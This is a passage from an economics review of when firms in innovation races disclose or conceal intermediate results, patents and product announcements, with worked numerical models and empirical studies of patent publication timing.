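A leader with a result of 0.2 continues only because it can disclose. Its result is too weak to lift any follower over the 0.25 threshold, so disclosing it can deter a rival but never encourage one. Disclosing a result of 0.3 helps rivals a little more, because followers with results between 0.20 and 0.25 improve enough to stay. Those with results between 0.11 and 0.20 exit.

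A leader with a result of 0.6 does better to keep it secret. Even a follower that had achieved nothing could use the result to reach 0.3, which is enough to continue against a committed leader. Disclosure would drive nobody out, and it would keep in the race the weakest 11% of followers, which would exit if the leader stayed silent.

The leader therefore discloses only results between about 0.18 and 0.39. A smaller spillover of 0.2 raises the upper limit to about 0.81, and a spillover below about 0.16 removes it. Leaders with the best results keep them secret unless rivals can make little use of what they read.

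The gains are modest in this example. Even the most effective disclosure raises the follower's chance of exit from 11% to only 25%. The leader still benefits, because it loses little by disclosing a middling result and a competitor would take only a fifth of its revenue.

### When silence deters as well

The example assumed that the follower's belief about a silent leader was fixed at 50%, but a rational follower would work out which leaders stay silent. With a spillover of 0.5, leaders with results below 0.18 stay silent because they have quit, and those with results above 0.39 stay silent because they are continuing in secret. A silent leader is therefore about 78% likely to be continuing. Knowing this, the follower is more cautious when the leader is silent, so leaders have less need to disclose. In equilibrium, the follower thinks a silent leader is about 80% likely to continue, and the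 leader discloses only results between about 0.18 and 0.31.

With a spillover of 0.2, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. In one equilibrium, every leader that continues discloses its result. The follower takes silence as proof that the leader has quit, so even leaders with the best results have a reason to disclose. In another, leaders disclose only results between about 0.18 and 0.61. The follower then thinks a silent leader is about 69% likely to be continuing, which is high enough for leaders with the best results to stay silent. The costs, competition and spillover are the same in both equilibria, so an outsider who knew only these could not predict how much a leader would disclose.

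Fiercer competition can remove the need to disclose. Suppose that *α* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.3. A follower that expects the leader to continue will exit unless its own result is at least 0.5, so half of all followers exit. Even a leader with the worst possible result therefore expects to earn 0.35 from an investment of 0.3, so it continues. The follower can work this out too, and assumes that the leader will continue whether or not the leader has disclosed anything. A disclosure would not change that belief, and it might help a weak follower to stay.

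Gill also found that, when spillovers are low enough, this case has equilibria in which the leader always discloses because the follower would otherwise suspect it of quitting. Gill thought these implausible, since a follower that saw no disclosure would have more reason to think the leader was relying on secrecy. The published version, Gill (2008), models the race as a contest for a patent and keeps the result that a leader with low development costs can deter rivals without disclosing. It adds that a patent office could reduce wasteful duplication by changing how often it grants a contested patent, which would change how many rivals the leader deters.

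A leader that everyone expects to finish therefore gains little by proving its commitment. Disclosure is more useful when rivals have good reason to think the leader might give up.

### Making a rival compete less hard

A follower that learns it faces a strong leader may stay in the market but scale back. Jansen's *The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm* (2005) models a firm that may have found a cheaper way to make a product. As in Anton and Yao's model, a rival that learns of the firm's low costs cuts its output. But the rival can also copy part of the new process, which lowers its costs and leads it to produce more.

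Let *s* be the share of the cost saving that the rival can copy, and *q* the probability that the rival would give to low costs if the firm stayed silent. Revealing low costs pays if

*s* < (1 − *q*)/2

A firm gains less by revealing its low costs if its rival already suspects them. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 40% chance that the firm has the cheaper process. If firms with low costs never disclose them, silence leaves this estimate at 40%, and disclosing is profitable only if *s* is below 0.3. If they always disclose, silence lowers the estimate to zero, and disclosing is profitable as long as *s* is below 0.5. A firm with low costs therefore always discloses them if *s* is below 0.3 and never does if *s* is above 0.5. Between these values, always disclosing, never disclosing and sometimes disclosing can each be an equilibrium. A firm with high costs prefers to stay silent, since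 its rival may think that its costs are low.

These results qualify a well-known argument that firms should reveal everything. If a rival knows that a firm has information it could prove at no cost, a firm with the best news will disclose it. Silence then looks worse, so a firm with the next best news discloses too, and so on until only a firm with the worst news is silent. Jansen found that this process, called unraveling, still occurs when spillovers are small but not when they are large.

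*Share to Scare* (Jansen, 2026) extends the analysis to two firms that can both share their technologies and copy each other's at no cost. In equilibrium, at most one firm shares, and its incentive is strongest for technologies of intermediate quality, much as in Gill's model. If one firm shares everything, the other has no reason to share its own technology, because revealing a worse one would make it look weak and its rival would certainly copy a better one.

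In an earlier version, Jansen (2023) compared these assumptions with conditions in the nineteenth-century British and American iron and steel industries. Firms there published unpatented improvements to their blast furnaces in engineering journals, and competitors adopted them. The case fits the model's assumptions better than its results, because sharing seems to have been common among these firms, not limited to one. There is also no sign that the published improvements discouraged anyone.

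When firms are still competing to innovate, their incentives to disclose also depend on how much of the revenue the winner can keep. *Strategic Information Disclosure and Competition for an Imperfectly Protected Innovation* (Jansen, 2010) models firms that can reveal how productive their research is. They disclose fully if the winner keeps all the revenue from its innovation or has no protection at all, but hide some or all of their information under partial protection. Under full protection, a firm could lose all the revenue to its rival, but without protection it can also benefit from the rival's success, so it has less reason to want the rival to give up.

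### Announcing products early

Firms often announce products long before they can sell them. Gill cites Bayus and colleagues, who counted 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995. Companies announced 60% of them at least six months before launch, and 22% at least a year before. Some observers thought companies made these early announcements to scare off competitors. For example, experts saw Netscape's early announcement of electronic publishing software as a move to keep Microsoft out of that market.

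Gill also suggests the Boeing 7E7, later sold as the 787, as a possible example. Boeing announced the concept in December 2002, more than five years before the aircraft was due to enter service. A month later it gave the project an official designation, which it said "signals the company's commitment" to building the plane. In June 2003 it revealed that it would make most of the primary structure from composite materials, and named the main composite. This resembles Gill's model, in which a leader reveals technical details to show that it will finish. But Gill doesn't show that deterrence was Boeing's motive or that any competitor changed its plans.

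The software figures have the same weakness, because they show that early announcements were common but not why companies made them. A company may announce a product early just to persuade customers to wait for it instead of buying a competitor's. Many of these announcements also gave rivals much less technical information than a research paper would, so they are weak evidence that leaders will publish enabling knowledge to deter rivals.

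An early announcement may also be a bluff. Competitors complained that Microsoft sometimes announced software it had not yet developed. According to Jansen (2005), the judge in a 1994–95 court case accepted that such announcements could harm competition but did not restrict them. Bayus and colleagues proposed that a rival might still believe an early launch date if missing it risks antitrust penalties, because only a company with low development costs would then promise that date.

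Patent applications provide better evidence, because the patent office publishes them and rivals can check what they contain. Glaeser and Landsman (2019), in *Deterrent Disclosure*, found that patent applicants in more competitive industries chose to have their applications published sooner. The pattern held when they used changes in import tariffs as an outside source of competition. This is consistent with firms disclosing to deter competitors, but it does not directly show that any competitor gave up. Applicants have also already filed for protection, so they risk less by disclosing than a leader with an unprotected intermediate result.

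Glaeser and Landsman's finding only partly agrees with Gill's model. In the model, fiercer competition makes a leader more likely to disclose if development costs are high, which matches their finding. If costs are lower, fiercer competition can move the leader from disclosing some results to disclosing none, because followers are already cautious enough.

### What deterrence requires

A follower should exit only if it believes what the leader has disclosed. Lichtman and colleagues assume that it does, and Gill assumes that the leader can either prove exactly how good its result is or say nothing. A complete method is hard to fake, but it also helps the follower most. Gill notes that the size of the spillover depends partly on how much detail the leader must release to be believed. In the worked example with fixed beliefs, the leader would disclose every result worth developing if proving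 it created a spillover of 0.15, but only a narrow range of results if the spillover were 0.5.

Even an announcement with no technical details can deter a follower if it is credible. In Angenendt and Ganglmair's model, a follower can spend money to develop its own version of a technology that the leader may already have. If the leader doesn't have it, success gives the follower an advantage in the market. If the leader has it and has applied for a patent, success only improves the follower's chance of avoiding a licence fee. In their numerical example, news of the patent application cuts the benefit of success from 2 to 0.375. A follower with a 50% chance of success would then no longer spend a third of a unit on research, as long as the news did not also make it more optimistic about its own chances.

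Gill's signal of commitment also depends on disclosure having a small cost and no benefit for a leader that is quitting. If such a leader gained even slightly more than this cost, perhaps because publishing improved its scientific reputation, it would disclose too, and the follower could no longer tell whether the leader was continuing. The argument therefore applies best where firms have no other reason to publish.

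The follower must also be close to giving up. In the second Lichtman example with an unchanged prize, the follower's chance of winning is worth 30 and staying in the race costs 35. Lichtman and colleagues mention in passing that a firm that loses a race still learns from competing and may find other uses for its research. If these benefits were worth just 6, the follower would stay.

Disclosure can help deter a rival only if the prize is not too large compared with the cost of development. In Gill's model, the most valuable possible innovation is worth 1, and the development cost *c* must be above a quarter, so the innovation must be worth less than four times its cost. If it is worth more, either the follower stays in the race whatever the leader discloses, or competition is so fierce that the leader doesn't need to disclose anything.

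These models have only one follower, and deterrence is harder with more. Suppose that a leader works at a rate of 2 and two followers work at a rate of 1 each. By Loury's formula, each follower has a 25% chance of winning. If the prize is 120 and staying in the race costs 35, that chance is worth only 30, so each follower would prefer to exit if the other stayed. But once one exits, the other's chance rises to a third, which is worth 40, so it stays. The first exit also raises the leader's chance of winning from 50% to 67%.

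## When news of success encourages rivals

A follower that learns it is behind may give up, as in Gill's model, but Gill's follower already knows that the research can succeed. For a follower that is unsure, the leader's success is also good news, because it shows that the problem can be solved. This news is a spillover even when the leader reveals nothing that would help the follower solve it.

### A race with an unknown success rate

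In Loury's model, firms know how fast they can expect to succeed. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, modelled a two-stage race in which they don't. When one firm completes an intermediate stage, the other finds out. The follower is now less likely to win, but it also learns that the project may be easier than it had feared, an effect Choi summed up as "If you can do that, why not me?" It may therefore work harder or less hard, depending on which effect is larger. Choi suggested that this could help explain why firms sometimes shelve an innovation instead of using it.

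Jansen (1999), in *Strategic Information Revelation and Revenue Sharing in an R&D Race*, called these the strategic effect and the informational effect. If only the strategic effect mattered, a leader that could prove an early discovery without revealing its contents would always do so. If the informational effect were stronger, the leader would keep quiet. The informational effect arises only when the firms face much the same problem, so that what is easy for one is easy for the other. Jansen's example, taken from Choi, is IBM's 1986 breakthrough in superconductivity, which set off a race to improve on it.

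News of success matters most to a follower that is losing hope. Malueg and Tsutsui found in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (1997) that firms unsure of their success rate grow more pessimistic the longer they go without a success, so they cut their research spending and may leave the race.

### An illustrative example

Suppose that in the earlier race, where two firms succeed at the same rate in both stages, the prize is 100 and the follower must spend another 22 to stay in. Only the first stage might be unsolvable. If it is solvable, each firm would take two years on average to solve it. The follower starts out 70% confident that it is solvable. If the follower expects the leader to announce any success at once, that confidence should fall to about 40% after fifteen months without a success by either firm. An even race for a solvable problem is worth 50 to each firm, so staying is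 worth 40% of that, or 20. This is less than the 22 the follower would have to spend, so it is about to exit.

The leader now announces that it has solved the first stage, without explaining how. The follower's estimate rises to 100%, while its chance of winning a solvable race falls from 50% to 25%. Staying is now worth 25, so the follower stays.

| Follower's estimate before the news | Value of staying before the news | After a bare announcement | After a full technical paper |
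|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | 25 | 50 |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 80% | 40 | 25 | 50 |

A bare announcement encourages a follower that thought the problem was probably unsolvable and discourages one that thought it was probably solvable. If staying in the race cost 30, the announcement would drive out the follower that had been 80% confident. A full technical paper encourages any follower that had doubts. More generally, a publication that gives the follower a chance *s* of completing the first stage at once encourages a follower that had put the probability of the problem being solvable below (1 + *s*)/2.

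The leader in the 40% case made a mistake by announcing. If it had kept quiet, the follower would have quit and the leader would have been certain to win eventually. Now the leader's chance of winning is 75%. The first section's condition for publishing doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the follower would stay in the race if the leader kept quiet.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) notes that news of progress makes a rival invest sooner if it still has a chance to catch up, but discourages it if the lead is insurmountable. Very little information seems to have been enough to prompt a rival in one case Ding cites, in which OpenAI reported that it had started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Products can also show that an approach works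 without fully explaining it. Reasoning models, AI models trained to work through a problem before answering, may be an example.

### Announcing early successes and hiding late ones

The leader in the example would have done better to wait for its rival to quit. Song and Zhao's model shows when waiting is the better choice. Firms can hide a first-stage success and can leave the race without their rival noticing. The first firm to disclose a first-stage solution receives a payment, *p*₁, but must split it if the rival has secretly solved the stage too. The first to complete the second stage wins the final prize, *p*₂. Work on the first stage costs *c* per unit of time, and work on the second is free.

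Song and Zhao found a single symmetric equilibrium, with two cutoff times. A firm that solves the first stage before the first cutoff discloses it immediately, while one that solves it between the two cutoffs hides it. A firm that hasn't solved it by the second cutoff exits.

Early in the race, the rival will keep working for some time and may well find the solution itself. By disclosing, the firm secures *p*₁ and keeps an even chance of winning *p*₂. Later, the rival is close to giving up, and disclosure would keep it in the race by showing that the first stage is solvable and providing the solution. If the firm stays silent and the rival quits without a solution, the firm eventually collects both rewards in full.

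Let *H* be each firm's success rate in the first stage if it is solvable, and *μ* its rate in the second. If firms stay in the race long enough, they hide successes for a period of

ln[*H*(*p*₁ + *p*₂)/(*Hp*₁ − *μp*₂)]/(*H* + *μ*)

before they exit. In Song and Zhao's numerical example, the firms start out 80% confident that the first stage is solvable, *H* is 1, *μ* is 0.5, *p*₁ is 1, *p*₂ is 0.2 and *c* is 0.8. If time is in years, a firm discloses a success in the first five weeks or so, hides one in the next ten, and then quits. If research costs only 0.2, firms keep disclosing for about sixteen months, but the hiding period is still ten weeks.

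The size of the final prize matters more. If *p*₂ were 1 instead of 0.2, the hiding period would grow from ten weeks to about eleven months, provided firms stayed in the race that long. If *p*₂ were 2 or more, firms would never disclose, because disclosure requires *Hp*₁ to exceed *μp*₂. The model therefore predicts secrecy throughout a race in which an intermediate result earns little by itself and most of the reward comes at the end. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) likewise finds that very large rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing interim breakthroughs.

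Bag and Dasgupta (1995), in *Strategic R and D success announcements*, had already found that firms announce early successes and suppress later ones. In the race they modeled, firms were also uncertain about each other's type. The order can reverse if a result becomes more valuable as its owner works on it. Song and Zhao cite a model by Bobtcheff and colleagues in which researchers withhold a result at first and publish it once it has matured.

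Song and Zhao contrast their result with Choi's, which they describe as showing that one firm's success always benefits its rival. Choi summarizes the result more cautiously, noting that the rival's worse position can outweigh the good news. The clearer difference between the models is that firms in Choi's cannot hide a success.

Hiding a success can itself make a rival quit. A firm that hears nothing late in the race must consider that its rival may already have succeeded, in which case solving the first stage would bring it only half of the rewards on average. When research is expensive, this possibility makes firms quit sooner. In the example with a cost of 0.8, the two firms do a combined 0.59 years of fruitless research before giving up, compared with 0.69 for a single firm working alone. When the cost is 0.2, the two firms persist slightly longer than a single firm would, because a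 rival's silence is weaker evidence that the problem is unsolvable.

### Announcing a patent application without the method

Angenendt and Ganglmair's model separates news of a leader's success from the technical knowledge that would help a rival. Patent offices generally publish applications after 18 months, but a leader can announce before then that it has filed one, without giving technical details. The follower then decides whether to pay for its own research. The firms compete in the market once before the application becomes public and once after.

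When the leader announces a success, the follower's own research becomes less valuable, because succeeding would now only save the follower a licence fee. But the follower also becomes more optimistic about succeeding. How much more optimistic depends on *τ*, the correlation between the firms' research prospects. If *τ* is 0, the leader's success is no evidence about the follower's chances, and if *τ* is 1, the follower's research would be certain to succeed.

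In Angenendt and Ganglmair's numerical example, the follower initially gives both firms a 50% chance of success, and research costs a third of a unit. If *τ* is 0.2, research is worth 0.51 to a follower that has learned nothing from the leader's silence, so it invests. After an announcement, research gives it a 60% chance of saving 0.375 in expected licence fees, which is worth only 0.23, so it doesn't invest. If *τ* is 0.9, research is worth 0.23 before the announcement and 0.36 after it, so the follower invests only after the announcement. With these numbers, announcements deter research when *τ* is below about 0.64 and trigger it when *τ* is above about 0.78. Between these values, the follower doesn't invest with or without an announcement.

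The leader also has to consider the first round of competition, before the follower can use any new technology. In that round, news of its advantage helps the leader under substitutes and hurts it under complements. Together, these effects produce four propositions:

| Correlation of research prospects | Effect on the follower's research | Leader's choice under substitutes | Leader's choice under complements |
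|---|---|---|---|
| Low (Propositions 1 and 2) | Deters it | Announces | Announces if secrecy is worth little in the market, sometimes announces if it is worth more, and otherwise stays silent |
| Intermediate (Proposition 3) | None | Announces | Stays silent |
| High (Proposition 4) | Triggers it | Stays silent unless the market benefit of announcing is large | Stays silent |

Proposition 3 is the classic result, and the others show how the follower's research can overturn it. Suppose competition is in complements and *τ* is 0.2. An announcement saves the leader 0.23 in licence fees that it would otherwise expect to lose. The leader always announces if secrecy could raise its first-round earnings by at most 7.5%, and never announces if secrecy could raise them by at least 15%. At 10%, it announces two-thirds of the time, so the follower can't be sure how to interpret silence.

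Under Proposition 4, the market benefit can be large enough that announcing and staying silent are both equilibria, in which case the leader prefers the silent one.

The model fits a leader protecting a finished invention better than one in the middle of a race. In the model, the leader has already applied for a patent, and the follower can match the leader's technology but not surpass it. Announcing an intermediate result would be riskier, because the follower could still overtake the leader.

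### Which industries announce patent applications

To test the model, Angenendt and Ganglmair searched American press releases from 2015 to 2021 and found 1,797 in which applicants announced that they had filed for a patent. They then identified each company's industry. To classify competition in an industry, they used quarterly accounts to estimate whether a firm's profit on extra sales rises or falls when its competitors sell more. They estimated that it falls in 159 industries (substitutes) and rises in 151 (complements).

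At least one company announced an application in 35.2% of the industries with substitutes and 29.8% of those with complements. The average number of announcing companies was 1.78 in the first group and 1.10 in the second. The difference in percentages could easily be due to chance. The evidence is stronger in a regression that accounts for how many of an industry's firms compete in substitutes and how many in complements, as well as its share of very small firms, which may announce applications to attract investors. In this regression, the odds of an announcement are a little over a third lower in an industry where 65% of firms compete in complements than in one where 65% compete in substitutes.

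Announcements were also less common in industries where companies described their products in similar terms, which Angenendt and Ganglmair used to measure how correlated research prospects were. This fits the prediction that leaders keep quiet when their success would encourage rivals. But companies with similar products also compete more closely for customers, so the measure may reflect that competition instead. Angenendt and Ganglmair did not test a further prediction, that the type of competition matters more when research prospects are more correlated. They also had no data on whether followers started or stopped projects after an announcement. The results are consistent with deterrence, but a leader that only wanted to influence rivals' output or prices would also announce more under substitutes.

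### Publishing patent applications early

Patent applications reveal much more than press releases because they must explain how to reproduce the invention. In *Deterrent Disclosure*, Glaeser and Landsman studied 206,636 successful US applications filed by publicly traded companies between late 2000 and 2006. Applicants who also sought protection abroad had to let the patent office publish their applications within 18 months, while others could wait until the office made its decision. On average, applicants could have waited 949 days but published after 446. They waited until the deadline for slightly over 20% of applications.

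The study, published in 2021, distinguishes product-market competitors, which sell to the same customers, from technological competitors, which work on similar inventions. Apple and Nokia competed in smartphones, for example, while Apple and Intel had similar patents but did not compete in selling semiconductors. Glaeser and Landsman expected product-market competition to speed up disclosure, because a leader has more reason to deter rivals, and technological competition to slow it down, because rivals can make better use of what they read.

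In the 2019 version, a one-standard-deviation increase in industry concentration, which usually means weaker competition, was associated with publishing about three months later. Glaeser and Landsman also tested the effect of import tariffs by comparing the same companies before and after each tariff change. When foreign sellers could keep 1% more of a good's value after tariffs, domestic applicants published 0.6% sooner, or about three days on average. Tariff increases and decreases had effects of similar size, and companies did not change their behaviour beforehand. This is good evidence that product-market competition makes companies publish sooner, although the effect of a small tariff change is modest.

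The evidence on technological competition is mixed. Patents took 0.03% longer to appear for each 1% increase in citations by later inventors, which suggests that applicants delay when rivals can learn more. But a broader measure of competition, based on research spending by companies with similar patents, showed no relationship with delay. Glaeser and Landsman caution that their other controls may have hidden one.

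Companies might also publish early to find customers for licences. Glaeser and Landsman reasoned that licensing would make competitors' products more similar to the applicant's, whereas deterrence would make them less similar. About three years after the patent's approval, they found that products were slightly less similar when the applicant had published earlier. Each 1% increase in the time since publication was associated with a 0.01% to 0.015% decrease in similarity, so doubling that time would correspond to a decrease of about 1%. This is closer to a test of deterrence than anything in the press-release study, but the effect is tiny and only just statistically significant. Similarity would also fall if competitors learned from the patent and designed different products around it.

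Even a leader that wants to discourage rivals may wait to publish until they can no longer catch up. Glaeser and Landsman describe how Henry Ford publicised the moving assembly line, which had cut the time to build some Model T components by almost 90%. He did so partly to show competitors the size of the company's cost advantage, but he let journalists describe the new factory in detail only once mass production was well under way. More than a decade later, the closest competitor's car still cost almost 30% more.

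The response to disclosure appears to vary by industry. Glaeser and Landsman cite a 2014 study by James, which found that competitors patented more when communications equipment firms disclosed more of their research, but less when pharmaceutical firms did. Patents protect drugs unusually well, so a drug company's lead may be harder to contest. That would fit Ding's distinction between leads that rivals can still overcome and those they cannot.

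## How much to reveal, and why the largest advances stay secret

A leader can usually publish only part of what it knows, for example by describing an early version of a process or leaving out the steps that took longest to get right. In Anton and Yao's 2004 model, a leader that has found a cheaper way to make a product decides whether to patent the process and how much of it to reveal. The follower does no research of its own. It sees what the leader has revealed and chooses whether to use it or keep the old process.

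### What a rival infers from a partial disclosure

Let *c* be the leader's cost of making one unit, which only the leader knows. The leader discloses enough for the follower to make a unit at cost *s* (here an amount of money, not the spillover share of earlier sections). The leader can withhold knowledge but cannot reveal more than it has, so *s* ≥ *c*. In the equilibria that Anton and Yao study, leaders with different costs make different disclosures, so the follower can infer *c* from *s* even though it cannot copy what the leader withheld.

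The leader gains from appearing to have low costs because outputs in this model are strategic substitutes, meaning that a firm produces less when it expects its rival to produce more. Suppose the price is 100 minus the firms' total output, the old process costs 60 a unit, and the leader's new process costs 50.

| What the follower knows | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
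| Nothing, so it assumes the leader's cost is still 60 | 18.3 | 13.3 | 336 |
| The leader's cost, but not its process | 20 | 10 | 400 |
| The leader's cost and its whole process, free to use | 16.7 | 16.7 | 278 |

When a follower believes the leader has low costs, it expects the leader to produce a lot and the price to be low, so it produces less. This lets the leader sell more. The leader wants the follower to know its cost but not its process. Since the follower has no reason to believe a claim without evidence, the leader has to reveal knowledge that the follower can use. Anton and Yao expect similar incentives when firms choose how much capacity to build, or when a lagging firm can redirect its research after learning how strong the leader is.

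### Small, medium and large inventions

Patents in this model protect the leader only partly. A follower that uses a patented disclosure expects to pay the leader a share *g* of its revenue in damages. *g* is the chance that a court finds infringement multiplied by the royalty it would set, so a 50% chance of a 20% royalty gives *g* = 0.1. With that value and the same market as before, Anton and Yao's formulas divide inventions into three groups.

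If the new process costs more than about 53.7, the follower doesn't imitate it, because the small cost saving isn't worth giving up a tenth of its revenue. The leader can then disclose safely, and it reveals everything, because if it revealed less, leaders with weaker inventions could make the same disclosure and appear to have stronger ones.

If the new process costs between about 34.9 and 53.7, the follower imitates it and accepts the risk of damages. The result resembles a licence in which the leader chooses how much technology to hand over and the court sets the fee. Revealing more now has a cost, because it makes the follower a stronger competitor. The follower produces

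[100 − 2*s*/(1 − *g*) + *c*]/(3 − *g*)

where *c* is the cost it infers. A lower *s* raises its output by making production cheaper, but also lowers its output by showing that the leader is strong. In equilibrium the two effects must cancel. If one disclosure made the follower produce less than the others did, every leader able to make that disclosure would choose it, and the follower could no longer infer anyone's cost. For the follower's output to stay the same, *s* must fall by (1 − *g*)/2 for each unit that *c* falls, which is 0.45 here. The leader therefore reveals less than half of each additional unit of cost it saves.

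If the new process lowers the leader's production cost below about 34.9, the leader does not patent it. Expected damages make up about 15% of the profit of a leader with a cost of 45, but would make up only 8% at a cost of 30. A strong leader therefore loses relatively little by giving them up, and doing so shows its strength because a weaker leader would lose by copying it. Since not patenting already signals strength, the leader can reveal much less. At a cost of 30, it reveals enough for the follower to produce at 51.3, compared with 43.0 if it had taken out a patent.

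| Leader's cost | Does it patent? | Cost the disclosure makes possible | Share of the cost saving revealed | Follower's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | Yes | 57 | 100% | Keeps the old process |
| 45 | Yes | 49.8 | 68% | Imitates and risks damages |
| 30 | No | 51.3 | 29% | Uses the disclosure freely |
| 10 | No | 41.3 | 37% | Uses the disclosure freely |

The leader with a cost of 30 reveals less than the leader with a cost of 45, even though it has twice as much to reveal. But it gains little by forgoing the patent, earning 925 instead of 916.

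The leader keeps large inventions mostly secret only if property rights are weak. In this example, once expected damages exceed about 30% of the follower's revenue, the leader patents even its largest inventions. With stronger rights, the leader also reveals more of its inventions in full. Doubling *g* to 0.2 raises the largest saving that the follower does not copy from about 6 to about 12, and as *g* approaches 1 the leader patents and reveals everything.

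Other models also predict that the strongest competitors disclose less, but for different reasons. In Gill's model, leaders keep their best results secret because even weak followers could use them to stay in the race. In Ding's model, more advanced AI companies withhold safety warnings more often because they lose more when a rival speeds up.

Anton and Yao suggest that Ford's openness about its assembly line was a disclosure of this kind. The company hadn't patented the processes, and one series of magazine articles about them became a 440-page book, though even that left out some of what a competitor would have needed to make the system work. Ford had other ways to show that its costs were low, such as aggressive pricing and a wage of $5 a day, double the going rate, so it is hard to tell how much the technical disclosures added.

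### Why the rival stays in the market

A follower with the old process would quit if it knew the leader's cost was below 20, but in Anton and Yao's model no leader can make it quit, however large the invention. Suppose a leader with a cost of 10 tried to force it out by disclosing just enough for it to produce at 55. The follower would quit if it believed the leader's cost was that low. But a leader with a cost of 50 could make the same disclosure, and the follower could compete profitably against that leader, so the disclosure can't convince it to leave.

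To prove that it is much stronger, the leader has to reveal more, which makes the follower strong enough to stay. A leader with a cost of 10 earns about 1,634 in equilibrium, but would earn 2,025 if the follower knew the leader's cost and quit.

This is a problem for the deterrence argument, since Gill assumes a leader can prove exactly how good its result is. But the follower in this model has no fixed costs, so it stays in the market if it can earn anything. A follower in a research race has to keep spending to stay in, so weaker proof might be enough to make it drop out.

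### When the patent itself is the signal

In an older model, from *Patents as Information Transfer Mechanisms* (Horstmann, MacDonald and Slivinski, 1985), the leader chooses whether to patent an innovation but not how much to reveal. Only the leader knows how much a follower could earn by imitating the innovation. A patent may leave room for a profitable imitation that doesn't infringe. In equilibrium, the leader patents only some of its innovations, and the follower stays out when it sees a patent and imitates when it doesn't. If the leader patented everything, a patent would be no evidence about whether imitation is profitable, and the follower would have more reason to try it.

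In Horstmann and colleagues' model, a patent discourages imitation partly because of what the follower infers from it. In Anton and Yao's 2004 model, the follower imitates medium-sized inventions despite the patent, because the leader has given it the knowledge to do so and the expected damages are small. Anton and Yao conclude that the older model best describes cases where property rights are strong.

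Strong patents do not always make leaders open, though. Anton and Yao (2003), in *Patents, Invalidity, and the Strategic Transmission of Enabling Information*, model a new product whose patent shuts the follower out completely unless a court strikes it down. The leader's disclosure affects competition only if that happens. If the chance of losing the patent falls from 20% to 2%, the expected gain from looking strong and the expected loss from helping a rival both fall tenfold, so the balance between them stays the same. The leader may therefore hold back a lot even when its patent is very likely to survive, and only the less capable leaders reveal everything.

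Courts do strike down commercially important patents. Anton and Yao give the example of Procter & Gamble's patent on a high-speed way to make elastic waistbands for disposable nappies. A court ruled it invalid in a dispute with Kimberly-Clark because a long-expired patent had already covered the idea.

### Do firms keep their largest inventions secret?

The evidence that firms keep their largest advances secret is mixed. Pajak (2009) tested this prediction in *Do Firms Rely on Big Secrets?*, using the French part of a 2004 European innovation survey. As predicted, larger innovations went with less use of patents relative to secrecy, but only in 7 of 21 innovative industries.

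There are also good reasons to patent a large invention. *The role of patents and secrecy for intellectual property protection* (Mosel, 2012) adds two factors that the 2004 model leaves out. A patent costs money to obtain and defend, which is easier to justify for a valuable invention. A rival may also make the same discovery independently, in which case secrecy gives no protection. Suppose an invention is worth 100 to the leader if it stays secret and no rival finds it, 60 if the leader patents it first, and nothing if a rival finds and patents it. Secrecy is then better only if the rival's chance of finding it is below 40%.

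With these additions, weak patents can produce an inverted U, in which firms patent mainly mid-sized inventions. Small inventions don't justify the cost of a patent, and rivals would copy large ones despite a patent. Mosel looked for this pattern among firms with fewer than 50 employees in 14 European countries. Firms were more likely to have applied for a patent if they had introduced a product that was new to the market, not just to the firm. This seems to contradict the idea that firms keep large inventions secret, but the comparison partly reflects what firms are able to patent, because a product that competitors already sell would usually fail the novelty test.

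The share of a firm's sales that came from its innovations is a better measure of their size, and patenting did follow an inverted U as this share grew, first rising and then falling. When Germany and Spain were analyzed separately, the inverted U appeared where patent rights were relatively weak, while patenting kept rising with size where they were stronger. Anton and Yao give property rights a similar role. But Mosel's data cover products already on sale, whereas the 2004 model best fits production processes, which are easier to hide. The data also record only whether a firm applied for a patent, not whether it relied on secrecy.

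Firms seem to treat patents and secrecy as alternatives. *Secrecy and Patents* examines the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that American states adopted to protect confidential business information. The law was associated with 38.6% fewer patents after one year and smaller reductions later. The association was stronger for companies that spent more on research and earned higher margins, presumably because they had more worth keeping secret.

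### Licensing an intermediate result

The leaders in these models have finished inventing, but Kim and Poggi consider a leader that is still racing and has reached an intermediate result, a faster technology for developing the product. They compare it to the messenger RNA technology that Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech used for their Covid-19 vaccines. Other companies used viral vectors, an existing technology, and did not have to solve the basic problems of messenger RNA first.

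In the model, two firms compete for a prize Π, and each pays *c* a year until one wins (*c* is now a running cost, not a production cost). A firm using the old technology succeeds at a rate of *λ*L a year, and the new technology raises this to *λ*H. A firm that finds the new technology can patent it and offer its rival a licence, or conceal it. A firm's expected payoff from developing the product is (its own success rate × Π − *c*) divided by the sum of the two firms' rates.

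Suppose that Π = 100, *λ*H = 2, *λ*L = 1 and *c* = 10. If both firms use the new technology, each can expect (2 × 100 − 10)/4 = 47.5. If only the leader uses it, and the follower knows this and uses the old one, the leader can expect 190/3 = 63.3 and the follower 90/3 = 30. The follower will therefore pay up to 17.5 for a licence, and Kim and Poggi assume the leader can charge the full amount.

| What the leader does | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Total |
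|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the technology free | 47.5 | 47.5 | 95 |
| Patents it and uses it alone | 63.3 | 30 | 93.3 |
| Patents it and sells a licence for 17.5 | 65 | 30 | 95 |

The prize is worth 100 whoever wins it, so sharing increases the firms' combined payoff only by ending the race sooner. It cuts the expected length of the race from four months to three, which saves the two firms 1.7 in running costs. That is the most the leader can gain by licensing the technology instead of using it alone. If it shares the technology and can't collect a fee, it loses 15.8. The leader therefore gains from disclosure only if it has a patent or some other way to make the follower pay almost the full value of what it learns.

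### When high stakes lead to concealment

The leader can do better by concealing the technology than by patenting it and using it alone, because a patent application reveals what the leader has. With that information, the follower would turn to the old technology and start developing the product at once. Otherwise, it may keep researching a technology the leader already has, and it can't win the race while doing so.

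This advantage ends if the follower also finds the technology and patents it. Strong prior-use rights make secrecy safer, because they let a firm keep using a technology that it developed in secret before someone else patented it. If the leader can prove prior use, both firms can use the technology. Otherwise, the leader has to buy a licence from the follower.

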